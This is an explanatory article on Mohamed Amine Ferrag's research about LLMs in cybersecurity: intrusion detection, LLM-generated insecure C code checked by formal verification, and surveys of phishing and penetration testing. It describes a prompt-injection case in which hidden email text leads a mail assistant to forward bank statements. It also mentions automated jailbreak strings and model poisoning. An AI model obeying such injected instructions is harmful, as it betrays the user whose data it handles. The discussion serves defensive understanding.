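# Mohamed Amine Ferrag on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the dual-use risks of large language models

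## Who Ferrag is and what his published views consist of

Mohamed Amine Ferrag is a computer scientist who works on cybersecurity. He trained in Algeria and now works in the United Arab Emirates. Since 2023 he has co-written a series of papers on how large language models (LLMs) affect computer security. LLMs are trained on large amounts of text and generate text or code in reply to a prompt. Most learn by predicting the next piece of a text, as *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) explains, and they can produce fluent statements that are false. The code they generate can also look right and run but be unsafe.

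Much of the subject concerns dual use, meaning that the same capability can serve both attackers and defenders. For example, a model that is good at spotting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that could let someone make a program misbehave or break its security, helps programmers fix them. It equally helps someone write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of such a flaw.

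Ferrag earned all his degrees at Badji Mokhtar–Annaba University in Algeria: a bachelor's in 2008, a master's in 2010, a doctorate in 2014 and a habilitation (a further qualification above the doctorate) in 2019. These dates come from FSE 2024's *Mohamed Amine Ferrag*, his profile at a software engineering conference, which also lists him as an associate professor at Guelma University in Algeria from 2014 to 2022. An older staff page, Guelma University's *Ferrag Mohamed Amine*, says he started there in October 2014 as an assistant professor. He was also a senior researcher at Nanjing Agricultural University in China from 2019 to 2022, and became a lead researcher at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi in 2022. He then moved to United Arab Emirates University (UAEU). The year of that move, 2025, comes from a recruitment site, AcademicJobs' *UAEU Top 1% Journal Honors*, but UAEU's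 own *CIT Faculty Member Selected as a Highly Cited Researcher 2025* (2025) confirms that he is an associate professor in its Department of Computer and Network Engineering.

### From network traffic to language models

Ferrag had been publishing for ten years before he wrote about LLMs. The dblp bibliography *Mohamed Amine Ferrag* starts in 2013 with a privacy scheme for ad hoc social networks, followed by work on authentication, smart electricity grids and blockchains. From about 2018, a growing share of the list is about intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic and raise an alarm when it looks like an attack. During his Nanjing years he applied intrusion detection to farms with connected sensors, and in 2020 he was first author of a comparison of deep learning methods for detecting intrusions.

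A detector of this sort learns from recorded traffic in which the attacks are labelled, so the recordings matter as much as the algorithm. For *Edge-IIoTset*, Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2022) built a test network to produce such recordings. It had more than ten types of device, including water-level detectors, heart-rate sensors and flame sensors, and they ran fourteen attacks against it. The attacks fall into five groups: flooding a device with requests until it stops responding, gathering information, intercepting traffic between two parties, injecting hostile input, and malware, which is software written to do harm. The team kept 61 of the 1,176 measurable properties of the traffic. Other researchers have used the dataset, including Maasaoui, Battou and colleagues, who tested their own detector on it and two other datasets in *Anomaly Based Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models*.

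Ferrag first used language models to detect attacks. In *Revolutionizing Cyber Threat Detection with Large Language Models*, Ferrag, Ndhlovu and colleagues (2023) presented SecurityBERT, a small model designed to run on connected devices and recognise the fourteen attacks in Edge-IIoTset. It adapts BERT, an older type of language model that is good at classifying text. SecurityBERT has about 11 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and it outputs only labels, not sentences. The paper calls it an LLM, but it doesn't meet the definition above.

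The difficulty was that BERT suits English and network traffic is mostly numbers. The authors' way round it was to turn each record of traffic into a sort of sentence. For every property they join the property's name, a dollar sign and its value, and put the result through a hash function *H*, which converts any input into a fixed-length string of characters that looks random but is always the same for the same input:

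$$\text{word} = H(\text{name} \,\|\, \texttt{\$} \,\|\, \text{value})$$

Here ∥ means "followed by". A connection to port 443 becomes one such word, a web request of type GET becomes another, and a whole record becomes a string of them. A tokenizer then cuts the words into pieces from a vocabulary of 5,000, and the model learns to match sequences to fifteen labels, one for normal traffic and one for each attack. The authors also used hashing so that a network's owner could send its traffic to an untrusted server for classification without revealing what was in it.

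They trained on 80% of the records and tested on the rest. SecurityBERT labelled 98.2% of the 441,371 test records correctly, compared with 97.14% for the best earlier system in their comparison and 51.3% for BERT without the hashing step. The model is 16.7 megabytes and takes about 0.16 seconds per classification on an ordinary server processor.

The 98.2% accuracy overstates how well the model classifies attacks, though. About 73% of the test records are normal traffic, so a program that always answered "normal" would score 73%. SecurityBERT labelled almost all the normal traffic correctly, but nearly all of its roughly 8,000 mistakes were among the 118,000 attack records, about 7% of which it mislabelled. It did much worse on some attacks, identifying 40% of the ransomware records and none of the 200 records of fingerprinting (probing a device to learn which operating system it runs).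 If every class counts equally, its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, is 0.84. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that figure in its survey of the field and remarks that nobody had verified whether the model generalises.

In the SecurityBERT paper, Ferrag and colleagues argue that these errors do little harm. The model labeled most of the missed ransomware as "backdoor" (malware that leaves an attacker a way back in) and much of the fingerprinting as a type of flooding attack, and they consider the two attacks in each pair similar in real traffic. As far as alarms are concerned, this seems half right to me, since a mislabeled attack still triggers one.

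The argument gets weaker once something acts on the label, because ransomware and a flood of packets need different responses. The same paper proposes automatic patching and network reconfiguration based on SecurityBERT's classification as future work.

The hashing also discards how close two values are. The values 100 and 101 produce unrelated strings, so the model can recognise a value only if it appeared in the training data. The test records came from the same test network as the training records, so the result is poor evidence of how the model would perform on other networks. The privacy claim is weaker than it sounds, because the scheme as defined has no secret key and there are only 65,536 possible port numbers. Anyone holding the hashed traffic could hash every port number and identify the originals by matching the hashes.

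In the SecurityBERT paper, only the defenders use a language model. Attackers send hostile traffic, and the paper does not discuss attackers with language models of their own. Ferrag had already treated learning systems as targets, however. In March 2023 he was first author of a study of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a shared model learns from.

### Whose views the papers carry

Web and news searches that left out his LinkedIn account found no interview, talk or post in which Ferrag gives his own views on the risks of LLMs. He submitted the download page for the Edge-IIoTset dataset, which he, Friha and colleagues sign as a team. The page gives terms of use and instructions for loading the data, but no opinion about AI. The remaining sources are his papers, and everything he has published on language models has co-authors. Up to May 2025, dblp lists only one paper under his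 name alone, a 2017 scheme for keeping household electricity use private.

Ferrag's position in the author lists varies. The first author of a computer science paper has usually done the largest share of the work. Ferrag is first author of SecurityBERT, of a 2024 survey of generative AI in cybersecurity, and of *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents. Norbert Tihanyi, a colleague at the Technology Innovation Institute, leads the research on insecure generated code. Its best-known product is FormAI, a collection of C programs written by an LLM and checked for flaws by formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show whether a program has a stated property. *The FormAI Dataset* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2023) introduced the collection and lists Ferrag fourth of six authors. He is third of five on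 its 2024 successor.

The sentences in the FormAI paper can't be assumed to be Ferrag's own wording, but he seems to have done more than lend his name to it. His FSE 2024 profile lists the creation of FormAI among his contributions, alongside Edge-IIoTset, and people normally supply their own conference profiles. He therefore probably stands behind the findings, though the design and emphasis may owe more to Tihanyi.

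Ferrag's name, by contrast, comes first on the surveys, but much of their content is other people's results. Other teams measured the attack success rates that the agent survey reports. Ferrag and his co-authors chose the studies, grouped them, and wrote the recommendations at the end. The adjectives in the surveys deserve little weight, since the agent survey calls an earlier survey, also by Ferrag and others, a "comprehensive and much-needed synthesis".

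The generative AI survey came out in May 2024 with six authors and the subtitle "All Insights You Need". *Blockchain and AI* (2026) cites it under a later title, with eight authors and a subtitle that mentions vulnerabilities. Anyone who wants to know when Ferrag's emphasis changed has to check which version a claim comes from.

### Three risks that are easy to confuse

Ferrag's papers deal with attackers who use LLMs, LLMs that write insecure code by accident, and attacks on systems built from LLMs. FormAI is almost entirely about the second of these. Ekelhart's (2024) lecture slides, *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*, divide the subject into the good (LLMs in defence), the bad (LLMs in attack) and the ugly (weaknesses within LLMs themselves). This scheme is useful, but it has no obvious place for insecure code that an LLM accidentally writes for a well-meaning programmer.

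The standard example of an attacker using an LLM is phishing, which means impersonating a trusted sender to get the victim to hand over a password or money, or to open a harmful file. Suppose a bookkeeper gets an email about an overdue invoice that names one of the firm's real suppliers, mentions last month's delivery, and has none of the clumsy phrasing that used to give such messages away. A criminal could always have written this email by hand in an hour, but with an LLM he can write a different one for every bookkeeper in the country. In the conference keynote *Cybersecurity in the Age of Generative AI*, Angin Ulkuer (2025) lists this kind of personalised phishing among the new threats and then turns to what defenders can do with the same technology. This is dual use in the strict sense, because the model has no defect and the firm's security staff could use it to write practice emails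 for training.

A language model can write insecure code by accident, even for a user who means no harm. Tihanyi and colleagues give a small example. They asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, for a C program that adds two numbers. The program it wrote works for most sums, but it stores each number in 32 bits, with a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. If the user adds 1 to that, the answer comes out as −2,147,483,648. When the researchers asked for a secure version without naming the flaw, the model added a check that the user had typed a number but didn't fix the overflow. GPT-4 behaved in the same way. The flaw is harmless in a toy calculator, but if a program uses the sum to decide how much memory to set aside, an attacker may be able to exploit it. Watching for malicious users would not prevent this, since the request was innocent, so somebody has to check the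 code.

In the remaining case, the LLM is the target. The danger grows when the model is part of an AI agent, which can call tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Sohrabi Safa (2026), in *Trustworthy AI*, allows for agents that are only partly autonomous. For example, an assistant might have access to its owner's mailbox and summarize new messages each morning. If one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the owner's bank statements to an outside address, the owner won't see it, but the assistant will read it and may follow it. This is called prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Ferrag and colleagues count it among more than thirty techniques for attacking such systems in their agent survey. The attacker doesn't need an LLM, and the attack can work even if the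 assistant's own code has no bugs. The damage depends largely on what the owner has allowed the assistant to do without asking.

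## 2023 to early 2024: insecure AI-generated code and checking it by proof

An experienced C programmer would quickly see why the program that adds two numbers goes wrong at 2,147,483,647 plus 1, but nobody can read a hundred thousand programs that carefully. For FormAI, Tihanyi and colleagues therefore used ESBMC, an open-source tool that looks for inputs that make a program break a rule. ESBMC reported an "arithmetic overflow on add" on line 8 of the adder, where the program computes the sum. It also produced a counterexample, the sequence of program states that leads to the error.

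### How ESBMC finds a flaw

ESBMC is a bounded model checker, which means it searches for a violation within a fixed number of program steps. It first translates the program into a graph of possible execution paths, and then into a set of states and transitions. Each state records the next instruction and the value of each variable. The user's input has no fixed value at this stage, so the two numbers in the adder can be any 32-bit values.

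ESBMC then writes the whole search as one logical formula. With words in place of most of the symbols that Tihanyi and colleagues use, it reads:

$$\text{Start}(s_1) \wedge \big[\text{Step}(s_1, s_2) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{Step}(s_{k-1}, s_k)\big] \wedge \big[\neg\text{Safe}(s_1) \vee \dots \vee \neg\text{Safe}(s_k)\big]$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the successive states of a run, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". "Start" requires the run to begin where the program begins. Each "Step" requires a state to follow from the previous one according to the program's instructions. "Safe" is the rule under test, and the last bracket requires at least one state to violate it. The formula can therefore be true only if the program has a run of at most *k* states that breaks the rule.

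A second piece of software, called a solver, looks for values that make the formula true. For the adder, the rule is that the sum must fit in 32 bits, and the inputs 2,147,483,647 and 1 violate it. The solver's values, read back in order, are the counterexample. If no such values exist, no run of that length breaks the rule. This check is much stronger than an ordinary test, which tries one pair of numbers, because the solver covers all of the roughly 18 quintillion possible pairs.

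Loops are the weak point of this method. A loop may run any number of times, so ESBMC copies out its body a set number of times and checks only those iterations. If a program has room for ten names and a loop that stores eleven, the error comes on the eleventh iteration, and a check that unrolls the loop once won't find it. FormAI's check unrolled each loop only once, so the authors labelled the programs that passed "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k". Passing proves that a program is free of flaws only when the bound covers every run to its end, and even then only for the kinds of flaw that ESBMC looks for.

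### What FormAI counted

GPT-3.5 wrote all the programs in the first FormAI dataset. Each prompt specified a C program on one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, in one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical". The prompt also included instructions to write at least 50 lines, be creative and make sure the program compiled, but none about security. The team generated 112,000 programs that compiled, averaging 79 lines each, within 24 hours and for about $200.

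ESBMC had 30 seconds for each program. It processed 106,139 of them and found at least one flaw in 57,389, or 54%. The paper's abstract gives 51.24%, which is 57,389 divided by all 112,000 programs, including the 5,861 that ESBMC couldn't process.

ESBMC found 197,800 flaws. Of these, 88,049 were buffer overflows in scanf and fscanf, two C functions that read input. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. Another 31,829 flaws were uses of a null pointer (a memory address that leads nowhere), and 23,312 were arithmetic overflows like the one in the adder.

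According to the abstract, the counterexamples eliminate any possibility of false positives. That is true only if ESBMC works correctly, and the FormAI programs exposed seven bugs in it. The count also leaves out real flaws. The team dropped reports about gets() from the published labels because ESBMC gave misleading line numbers for them. This function reads input with no limit on its length, so calling it is one of the easiest ways to write an exploitable C program.

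### Nine models and no fixed bound

In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) point out that their original check would have passed a program whose first violation appeared at the second level of loop unrolling. For the new dataset, FormAI-v2, they had ESBMC unroll loops progressively further until it found a violation, proved that there was none, or reached a 500-second limit.

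They had first compared settings on a sample of 1,000 programs. With loops unrolled once and 1,000 seconds allowed per program, ESBMC flagged 428 programs and passed 538. With no limit on unrolling and at most 300 seconds per program, it flagged 491 and passed 471, but the whole run took about four times as long. So at least 67 of the original passes depended on the bound. Raising the bound alone doesn't solve the problem. When they unrolled loops ten times and allowed one second per program, ESBMC reached no verdict on 684 of the 1,000.

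The nine models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, where several of the authors worked. Together the models wrote 331,000 programs that compiled, and 310,531 remained after the team removed near-copies. ESBMC flagged 62.07% of these, proved 8.27% free of the flaws it checks for, and ran out of time on 26.99%. The rest caused errors in the tool.

| Model | Flagged | Verified | Out of time |
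|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 51.30% | 12.36% | 31.78% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.71% | 15.48% | 29.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.14% | 4.23% | 36.77% |
| Falcon-180B | 62.07% | 6.48% | 28.67% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.08% | 8.36% | 25.88% |
| Falcon2-11B | 63.16% | 10.28% | 24.56% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.91% | 9.49% | 24.13% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.07% | 7.29% | 26.09% |
| Gemma-7B | 67.01% | 11.62% | 16.30% |

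Ferrag and his co-authors decline to name a best model. They suggest that flaws per line may be the fairest measure, since a longer program has more chances to contain flaws. GPT-4o-mini does best on that measure, with 16.5 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 29.5 for GPT-3.5 and 43.7 for Gemma-7B.

Even this modest ranking is uncertain, because ESBMC ran out of time on more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's programs. The true share of its programs with a detectable flaw could be from 57% to 96%. For Gemma-7B, at the bottom of the table, the range is 67% to 88%. ESBMC flagged 93% of the GPT-4o-mini programs on which it reached a verdict, the highest share for any model. The figures are good evidence that all nine models often wrote flawed C, but they don't reliably show which model was safest.

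ESBMC found 765,366 flaws. Ferrag and his co-authors report an average of 3.97 per file, but that counts only flagged programs, and the average across the whole dataset is about 2.5. They also weaken their earlier claim about false positives, now writing that the method minimizes them. By then their programs had exposed seventeen bugs in ESBMC, and its developers had fixed thirteen of them.

### Sending the counterexample back to the model

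A counterexample identifies the faulty line and the type of error, information also needed to repair the program. Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues (2023) built a repair tool on this idea before they published FormAI, and described it in *A New Era in Software Security*. Yiannis Charalambous of the University of Manchester was first author of the paper's original version, from May 2023, and Ferrag was fifth of six.

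The tool, ESBMC-AI, first runs ESBMC on a program. If ESBMC finds a violation, the LLM receives the code and the counterexample and rewrites the program. ESBMC then checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until a version passes.

One of the paper's examples shows why the model needs the help. A short program multiplies 456,533 by itself and stores the result in 32 bits. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether anything would overflow, it gave the product as 208,598,234,889 and stated that this fits in a 32-bit variable, although the limit is about 2.1 billion. Given ESBMC's report, the model switched to a larger variable type, and the program passed.

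The 2023 version reports a success rate of "up to 80%" within three rounds. That figure comes from buffer overflows, which the tool repaired in 16 of 20 attempts. It repaired 14 of 20 dereference failures, which are errors in following a pointer. With only 20 attempts, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%. According to the paper, the model was likely to introduce new errors after four or five rounds.

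A June 2024 revision is much better evidence. It used GPT-4o to repair programs from FormAI, and human experts inspected 1,337 of the repairs. The success rate was 90.4% for buffer overflows in scanf and 86.5% for division by zero, but only about 70% for addition overflows and for reading or writing outside an array.

However, the check on those repairs was weak. ESBMC had ten seconds, a limit Tihanyi and colleagues reasonably chose so that the tool could respond while a programmer was working. It also unrolled each loop only once, the same bound that had produced misleading passes in FormAI, so a repair that fails on a loop's second iteration could pass the check.

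ESBMC has another limitation that no bound would remove. It checks whether a program breaks certain rules, but not whether the program does what it is meant to do. If the model "repaired" a faulty search function by deleting it, the result could pass. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so the authors relied on the human inspections and on measures of how much the code's structure had changed. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, presents the formal check as the advance over earlier repair systems, which accepted a fix if it passed a set of tests. But the two checks catch different mistakes, and a good set of tests would fail if the search function were missing.

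### From violated rules to insecure software

The FormAI-v2 paper calls it "irresponsible" to put LLM-generated code directly into production software without oversight from experienced engineers. It doesn't go as far as saying that LLMs are making software in general less secure, even though more than half of these programs contain flaws and programmers everywhere use the same few models. That conclusion would also require evidence that attackers could use the flaws and a comparison with human programmers, which the datasets don't provide.

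To exploit a flaw, an attacker must be able to reach it and gain something from it. If someone runs the adder on his own computer and types in 2,147,483,647, the overflow affects only him. It becomes serious when a stranger can supply the numbers and the program relies on the sum. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that ESBMC detects safety problems as well as exploitable ones, and that an attack may need several weaknesses in combination. They don't estimate how many of the flagged programs an attacker could exploit.

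This omission matters because it affects the largest category in the first dataset. The FormAI-v2 paper counts three flaws in the adder: the arithmetic overflow and two buffer overflows, one for each number it reads. But when scanf reads a whole number, it writes one integer into a variable of exactly that size, so the input can't spill into neighbouring memory however many digits the user types. The code is still flawed, because the C standard leaves the result undefined if the number is too large, but calling this a buffer overflow makes it sound far more dangerous than it is.

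Reading text of unlimited length into a fixed space is a different problem, and a well-known route for attackers. The published totals count both cases under one heading, which covers 45% of all flaws in the first dataset, where it includes fscanf, and 28% in the second. The share of seriously flawed programs could be well below the headline figures, but finding out would require separating the two cases.

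On the other hand, ESBMC misses whole classes of exploitable flaw. For example, it can't detect SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, because that would require a mathematical model of how the database processes them. It also doesn't check for weak encryption. The true share of exploitable programs could therefore be higher or lower than the headline percentages.

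The authors also argue that asking for secure code doesn't solve the problem. The adder partly supports this, since a general request for security left the overflow in place. They report that GPT-4 failed even when asked specifically to prevent the overflow, but the code they print as proof looks correct. It compares the second number with the room left below the maximum, or above the minimum, and stops with an error message if the sum wouldn't fit. If this check runs before the addition, it catches every case.

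Neither FormAI paper includes ESBMC results for code that people wrote for the same tasks. Both papers list collections of human-written code, including DiverseVul, in which only 7% of the samples are vulnerable. That figure can't be compared with FormAI's 54%, because DiverseVul consists of single functions and counts a function as vulnerable if a later security fix changed it. A better comparison is hard to make because most collections of real-world code contain fragments that don't compile on their own.

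The FormAI-v2 paper comes closest to a reply when it compares how often each of C's 32 keywords appears in the models' code and in human code. It finds that the two closely resemble each other. This suggests that the programs look like ordinary C, but keyword frequency doesn't measure security. The paper also traces the models' mistakes to flawed human code in their training data. If that is right, human programs might well fail the same check at a similar rate.

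Studies comparing programmers with and without AI assistance have produced conflicting results. Tihanyi and colleagues report that, in a Stanford University study by Perry and colleagues, programmers using an OpenAI coding model were at higher risk of introducing security flaws. In an experiment with 50 students, Sandoval and colleagues found that those with an AI assistant introduced flaws at the same rate as those without.

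The tasks may partly explain the difference. Perry's participants did tasks such as encrypting text and signing messages, where the danger is choosing an unsafe method, while Sandoval's all worked on a single programming problem. Neither result transfers easily to FormAI, in which no human edits the code.

The two FormAI papers also cite a study of GitHub's Copilot by Pearce and colleagues, but their descriptions of it are incompatible. According to the first paper, people using Copilot wrote more vulnerable code, while according to the second, they used it to solve arithmetic operations accurately. Neither description is a safe basis for a claim about human programmers.

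The case for checking AI-generated code before use still holds, because it doesn't depend on people writing safer code. The percentages are more dated, since all nine models are from 2024 or earlier. Comparisons between generations from the same developer are ambiguous. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, the number of flaws found per line fell by almost half, but the share of programs on which ESBMC ran out of time rose from 26% to 37%. ESBMC flagged a slightly larger share of programs from Falcon2-11B than from the older Falcon-180B, but the newer model is also far smaller.

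## 2024 to early 2025: what his surveys say about attackers and defenders

The programs in FormAI were insecure by accident, and the experiments involved no attackers. Ferrag discusses attackers who use LLMs mainly in his surveys. In *Generative AI and Large Language Models for Cyber Security*, Ferrag, Alwahedi and colleagues (2024) cover the whole field, from chip design to spam filters, and list FormAI among the datasets of vulnerable code. They posted the survey in May 2024 and revised it in January 2025.

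In the revised introduction, they call LLMs "a game-changing technology" that could significantly improve cybersecurity. They list nine uses and present them all as help for defenders: detecting threats, automating routine work such as patching, catching phishing emails, investigating past attacks, penetration testing, verifying network protocols, responding to incidents, answering users' questions and training staff.

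### Phishing, malware and exploits

The survey has no chapter on attackers who use LLMs, only scattered remarks. The most general is in its description of GPT-4, where Ferrag and colleagues write that cybercriminals could use the model for a wide range of attacks, such as social engineering (tricking people instead of breaking software), but that it could also make people less likely to fall for them. They give no evidence for either claim.

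Ferrag and his co-authors describe a study in which Heiding and colleagues compared phishing emails written by GPT-4, emails that people designed with a method that exploits cognitive biases, and emails that combined the two approaches. The emails designed by people alone got the most clicks. Heiding and colleagues also discussed how AI lowers the cost of a phishing campaign, and found that LLMs were often better than people at recognising phishing.

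The survey covers malware almost entirely from the defender's side. The studies in its malware section classify malicious programs or analyse their code. Patsakis and colleagues, for example, used LLMs to decode disguised scripts from the Emotet malware campaign and recovered about 70% of the web addresses hidden in them. Ferrag and colleagues also report a finding from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests by Meta, that models with coding abilities are better at generating exploits.

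The most striking attack in the survey gets little attention. Ranade and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write fake threat intelligence, meaning reports about attackers and their methods. Professional threat hunters were as likely to believe the fakes as the real reports. When the researchers fed the fakes into a database that security software relied on, the software produced false conclusions. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the attack did not require a powerful model.

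In *Advancing Cybersecurity with LLMs*, a December 2024 survey of intrusion detection, Hamouda, Ferrag and colleagues warn more directly that people could misuse LLMs to generate phishing emails or automate sophisticated attacks. Two of their three countermeasures make detectors harder to fool but don't prevent this misuse. These are adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, and robust loss functions, which reduce the influence of misleading examples during training. They also propose "clear policy frameworks", which could in principle restrict misuse, but they don't say what the policies should contain.

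In these remarks, Ferrag and his co-authors say that LLMs can help attackers and that AI makes phishing cheaper and more convincing. They don't discuss how much skill an attacker still needs, whereas many writers on AI and security argue that LLMs let people with little technical skill carry out attacks that once took an expert.

### A script with two users

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Ferrag and colleagues suggest that LLMs could write or adapt scripts for this work, including for scanning systems, mapping networks and "exploiting known vulnerabilities", and they list this only as a benefit.

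Suppose a hospital hires a tester, who asks an LLM for such a script. The script finds every machine on the hospital's network, works out which software each one runs and compares the versions with a public list of flaws. One server is two years out of date, and the script uses a published flaw to get in. The tester reports this, and the hospital updates the server. A criminal could run the same script against the same server and then encrypt the patient records for ransom. Up to the break-in, the only difference might be that the tester has the hospital's permission, which the model can't check.

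Once a flaw is publicly known, the software's maker has usually issued a fix, and the outcome depends on whether the defender installs it before an attacker uses the flaw. An LLM that cuts the time needed to write an exploit from a week to an hour helps the attacker immediately, but it helps a defender such as a hospital only if somebody also patches faster. Ferrag and colleagues list patch management among the tasks LLMs could automate, but they never compare the speed of patching with the speed of attack. They had reason to, since their bibliography includes a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues, "LLM agents can autonomously exploit one-day vulnerabilities". One-day vulnerabilities are publicly known flaws that some systems still have.

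Model developers could train their models to refuse requests for exploits, but the models would then refuse the hospital's tester too. The survey describes a measure of this problem in CyberSecEval 2, the False Refusal Rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model turns down because they look dangerous. Ferrag and colleagues don't say what rate they would accept.

Their own experiments also measure knowledge that could help either defenders or attackers. They test models with CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 cybersecurity questions that Tihanyi, Ferrag and others built, and treat a high score as a sign that a model would be useful in security work. Their table of benchmarks lists CyberMetric alongside part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose multiple-choice questions test for potentially dangerous knowledge. A model that knows how attacks work would tend to do well on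 both tests.

A second experiment, on hardware, is harder to interpret. The researchers took samples from about 10,000 pieces of chip-design code, planted bugs in working designs, and asked 19 models a yes-or-no question about whether the code had a problem. Llama 3 and Mixtral did best. The score is the share of samples in which the model found the bug, and the paper mentions no score for clean designs, so a model that always answered "yes" would look perfect. Asking for the type of flaw is a better test, and Llama 3 did poorly on it.

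### The filter that blocked 95%

The survey's fullest account of attackers using AI is a story about phishing. A large company installs an LLM-based filter, which at first blocks 95% of phishing attempts. Attackers then use AI to write emails that imitate the company's official style and include personal details about its customers. The filter becomes less effective, and many more attacks succeed.

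Ferrag and colleagues cite no source for this. They don't name the company, date the events or say what share of emails the filter blocked afterwards. None of the five challenges in that part of the survey has a citation, and the next challenge includes a similar story about an unnamed corporation whose LLM missed an attack. Both stories read like illustrations, though Ferrag and colleagues present them as events, so the 95% figure shouldn't count as evidence.

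The story could still describe a real danger, but the study by Heiding and colleagues suggests a different one. A simple formula separates the two:

$$V = N \times (1-b) \times c$$

Here *V* is the number of victims, *N* the number of phishing emails sent, *b* the share the filter blocks and *c* the share of delivered emails that fool the reader. If attackers send 100,000 emails, the filter blocks 95% and one in ten delivered emails fools its reader, there are 500 victims. In the survey's scenario, AI makes the emails more convincing, so *b* falls. A fall to 90% would double the number of victims.

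Cheaper writing increases *N* instead. If an LLM lets the criminal send five times as many emails for the same money, there are 2,500 victims, even though the filter and the readers do as well as before. In Heiding's comparison, the human method drew more clicks than GPT-4 alone, so cost was the stronger argument for concern at that point. Retraining the filter addresses the first problem but only partly offsets the extra volume, so the company would also need ways to limit the damage after somebody clicks.

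The detection results in the survey don't show how well a filter would do against AI-written phishing emails. Koide and colleagues report 99.70% accuracy for an LLM-based phishing detector. Jamal and colleagues trained another detector on 4,825 ordinary emails, 747 spam emails and only 189 phishing emails. Such an imbalance can inflate accuracy, as it did for SecurityBERT, so they added artificial examples of the rarer kinds. A test of the survey's story would measure the share of AI-written phishing that gets past a filter trained on older emails.

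### Power grids and water plants

In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Yigit, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) describe the cyberattack that cut off electricity in part of Ukraine in December 2015, and note that it began with phishing. Their list of threats includes malware, ransomware, phishing and zero-day exploits, which use flaws that nobody has yet patched. They don't mention attackers using LLMs for any of these, although Ferrag, the second author, was publishing his own survey in the same month.

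The paper discusses LLMs only as defensive tools. An energy company might have GPT-4 read online forums, threat reports and system logs for signs of a coming attack. A transport authority could use BERT to search incident reports after a breach, and a water plant might use T5 to draft compliance reports. Every example describes what an organisation could do, although Yigit and colleagues introduce them as real-world applications and call the last one a case study. They note one risk in the energy example, which is that the company would be sending sensitive data to an outside provider, so they suggest running a specialised model in its own data centre.

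They miss another problem. A model that reads forums for warnings will also read whatever attackers post there, and Ranade's fakes had deceived professionals. Running the model in-house would keep the company's data private but wouldn't protect the model from false posts.

Yigit, Ferrag and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and LLMs for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, reuse much of this text and add material on benchmarks and on AI agents as defenders. Their new introduction reports that organisations faced an average of 1,308 cyberattacks a week in the first quarter of 2024, 28% more than in the previous quarter but only 5% more than a year earlier. They don't attribute any of the increase to AI. Chatbots had spread widely during that year, so the figures give little support to the idea that LLMs had already caused a surge in attacks. LLMs may still have made individual attacks more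 effective, which a count of attacks wouldn't show.

### What he advises defenders to do

Most of the practical advice in the 2024 survey comes from a chapter on the weaknesses of LLMs. The chapter follows a list by OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. The advice therefore mostly protects systems built from LLMs, and only some of it helps against criminals who use LLMs.

| Advice | What it protects against | Does it answer attackers who use LLMs? |
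|---|---|---|
| Validate the model's output | Harmful code in an answer reaching a browser or database | No |
| Limit the privileges of models and plugins | A hijacked model doing wide damage | No |
| Require the user's consent for sensitive actions | Prompt injection | No |
| Red-team the system, by attacking it to find its flaws | Known weaknesses in LLM applications | Partly, if the testers check whether the model will help an attacker |
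| Monitor prompts and behaviour | Misuse and breaches | Partly, if the attacker uses a monitored model |
| Retrain on new attacks | Outdated detectors and tricks that get round safeguards | Yes, for phishing filters |
| Retrieve current vulnerability data | Advice based on old information | Yes, but only for published flaws |

The first three are sound engineering. Requiring an assistant to ask before it forwards bank statements to a stranger gives the owner a chance to notice an injected instruction. If the assistant has no access to the statements, the instruction fails even when the owner approves it without reading. Limiting privileges is therefore the stronger protection, though it also makes the assistant less useful.

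In the survey, Ferrag and colleagues respond to AI-written phishing directly by proposing that filters be retrained. They admit that this takes substantial money and expertise, and that organisations hesitate to share the data it needs. A filter trained on past emails also always lags behind attackers, who can rewrite their messages immediately.

For vulnerability data, they recommend retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The documents would come from sources such as CVE, a public list of specific known flaws. This fits the hospital example well, because the model could alert the hospital to a flaw made public after the model was trained. But the alert does little good until somebody installs the fix, and the list won't include zero-day flaws.

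This advice should give more weight to safeguards in the model itself. The survey describes work by Zou and colleagues, who automatically generated strings of text that make a model answer requests it should refuse. Ferrag and colleagues recommend better training, monitoring for suspicious prompts and regular updates. These measures address attackers who use LLMs, but only if a company hosts and monitors the model they use.

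A criminal can avoid that monitoring by running a model on his own computer, and other advice in the survey would help him do it. The authors explain how to compress a model so that it needs about 9 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 32 and fits on a consumer graphics card. They recommend this to defenders with small budgets, and it is good advice for a small hospital that wants to keep its data in-house. They don't mention that it could also help a criminal hide his prompts from model providers.

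They even present one compression method, Half-Quadratic Quantization, as a protection, on the grounds that less precise numbers make a model harder to reverse engineer or tamper with. That is unconvincing, because anyone who holds the compressed file can still run, copy or alter it.

### A new title for the survey

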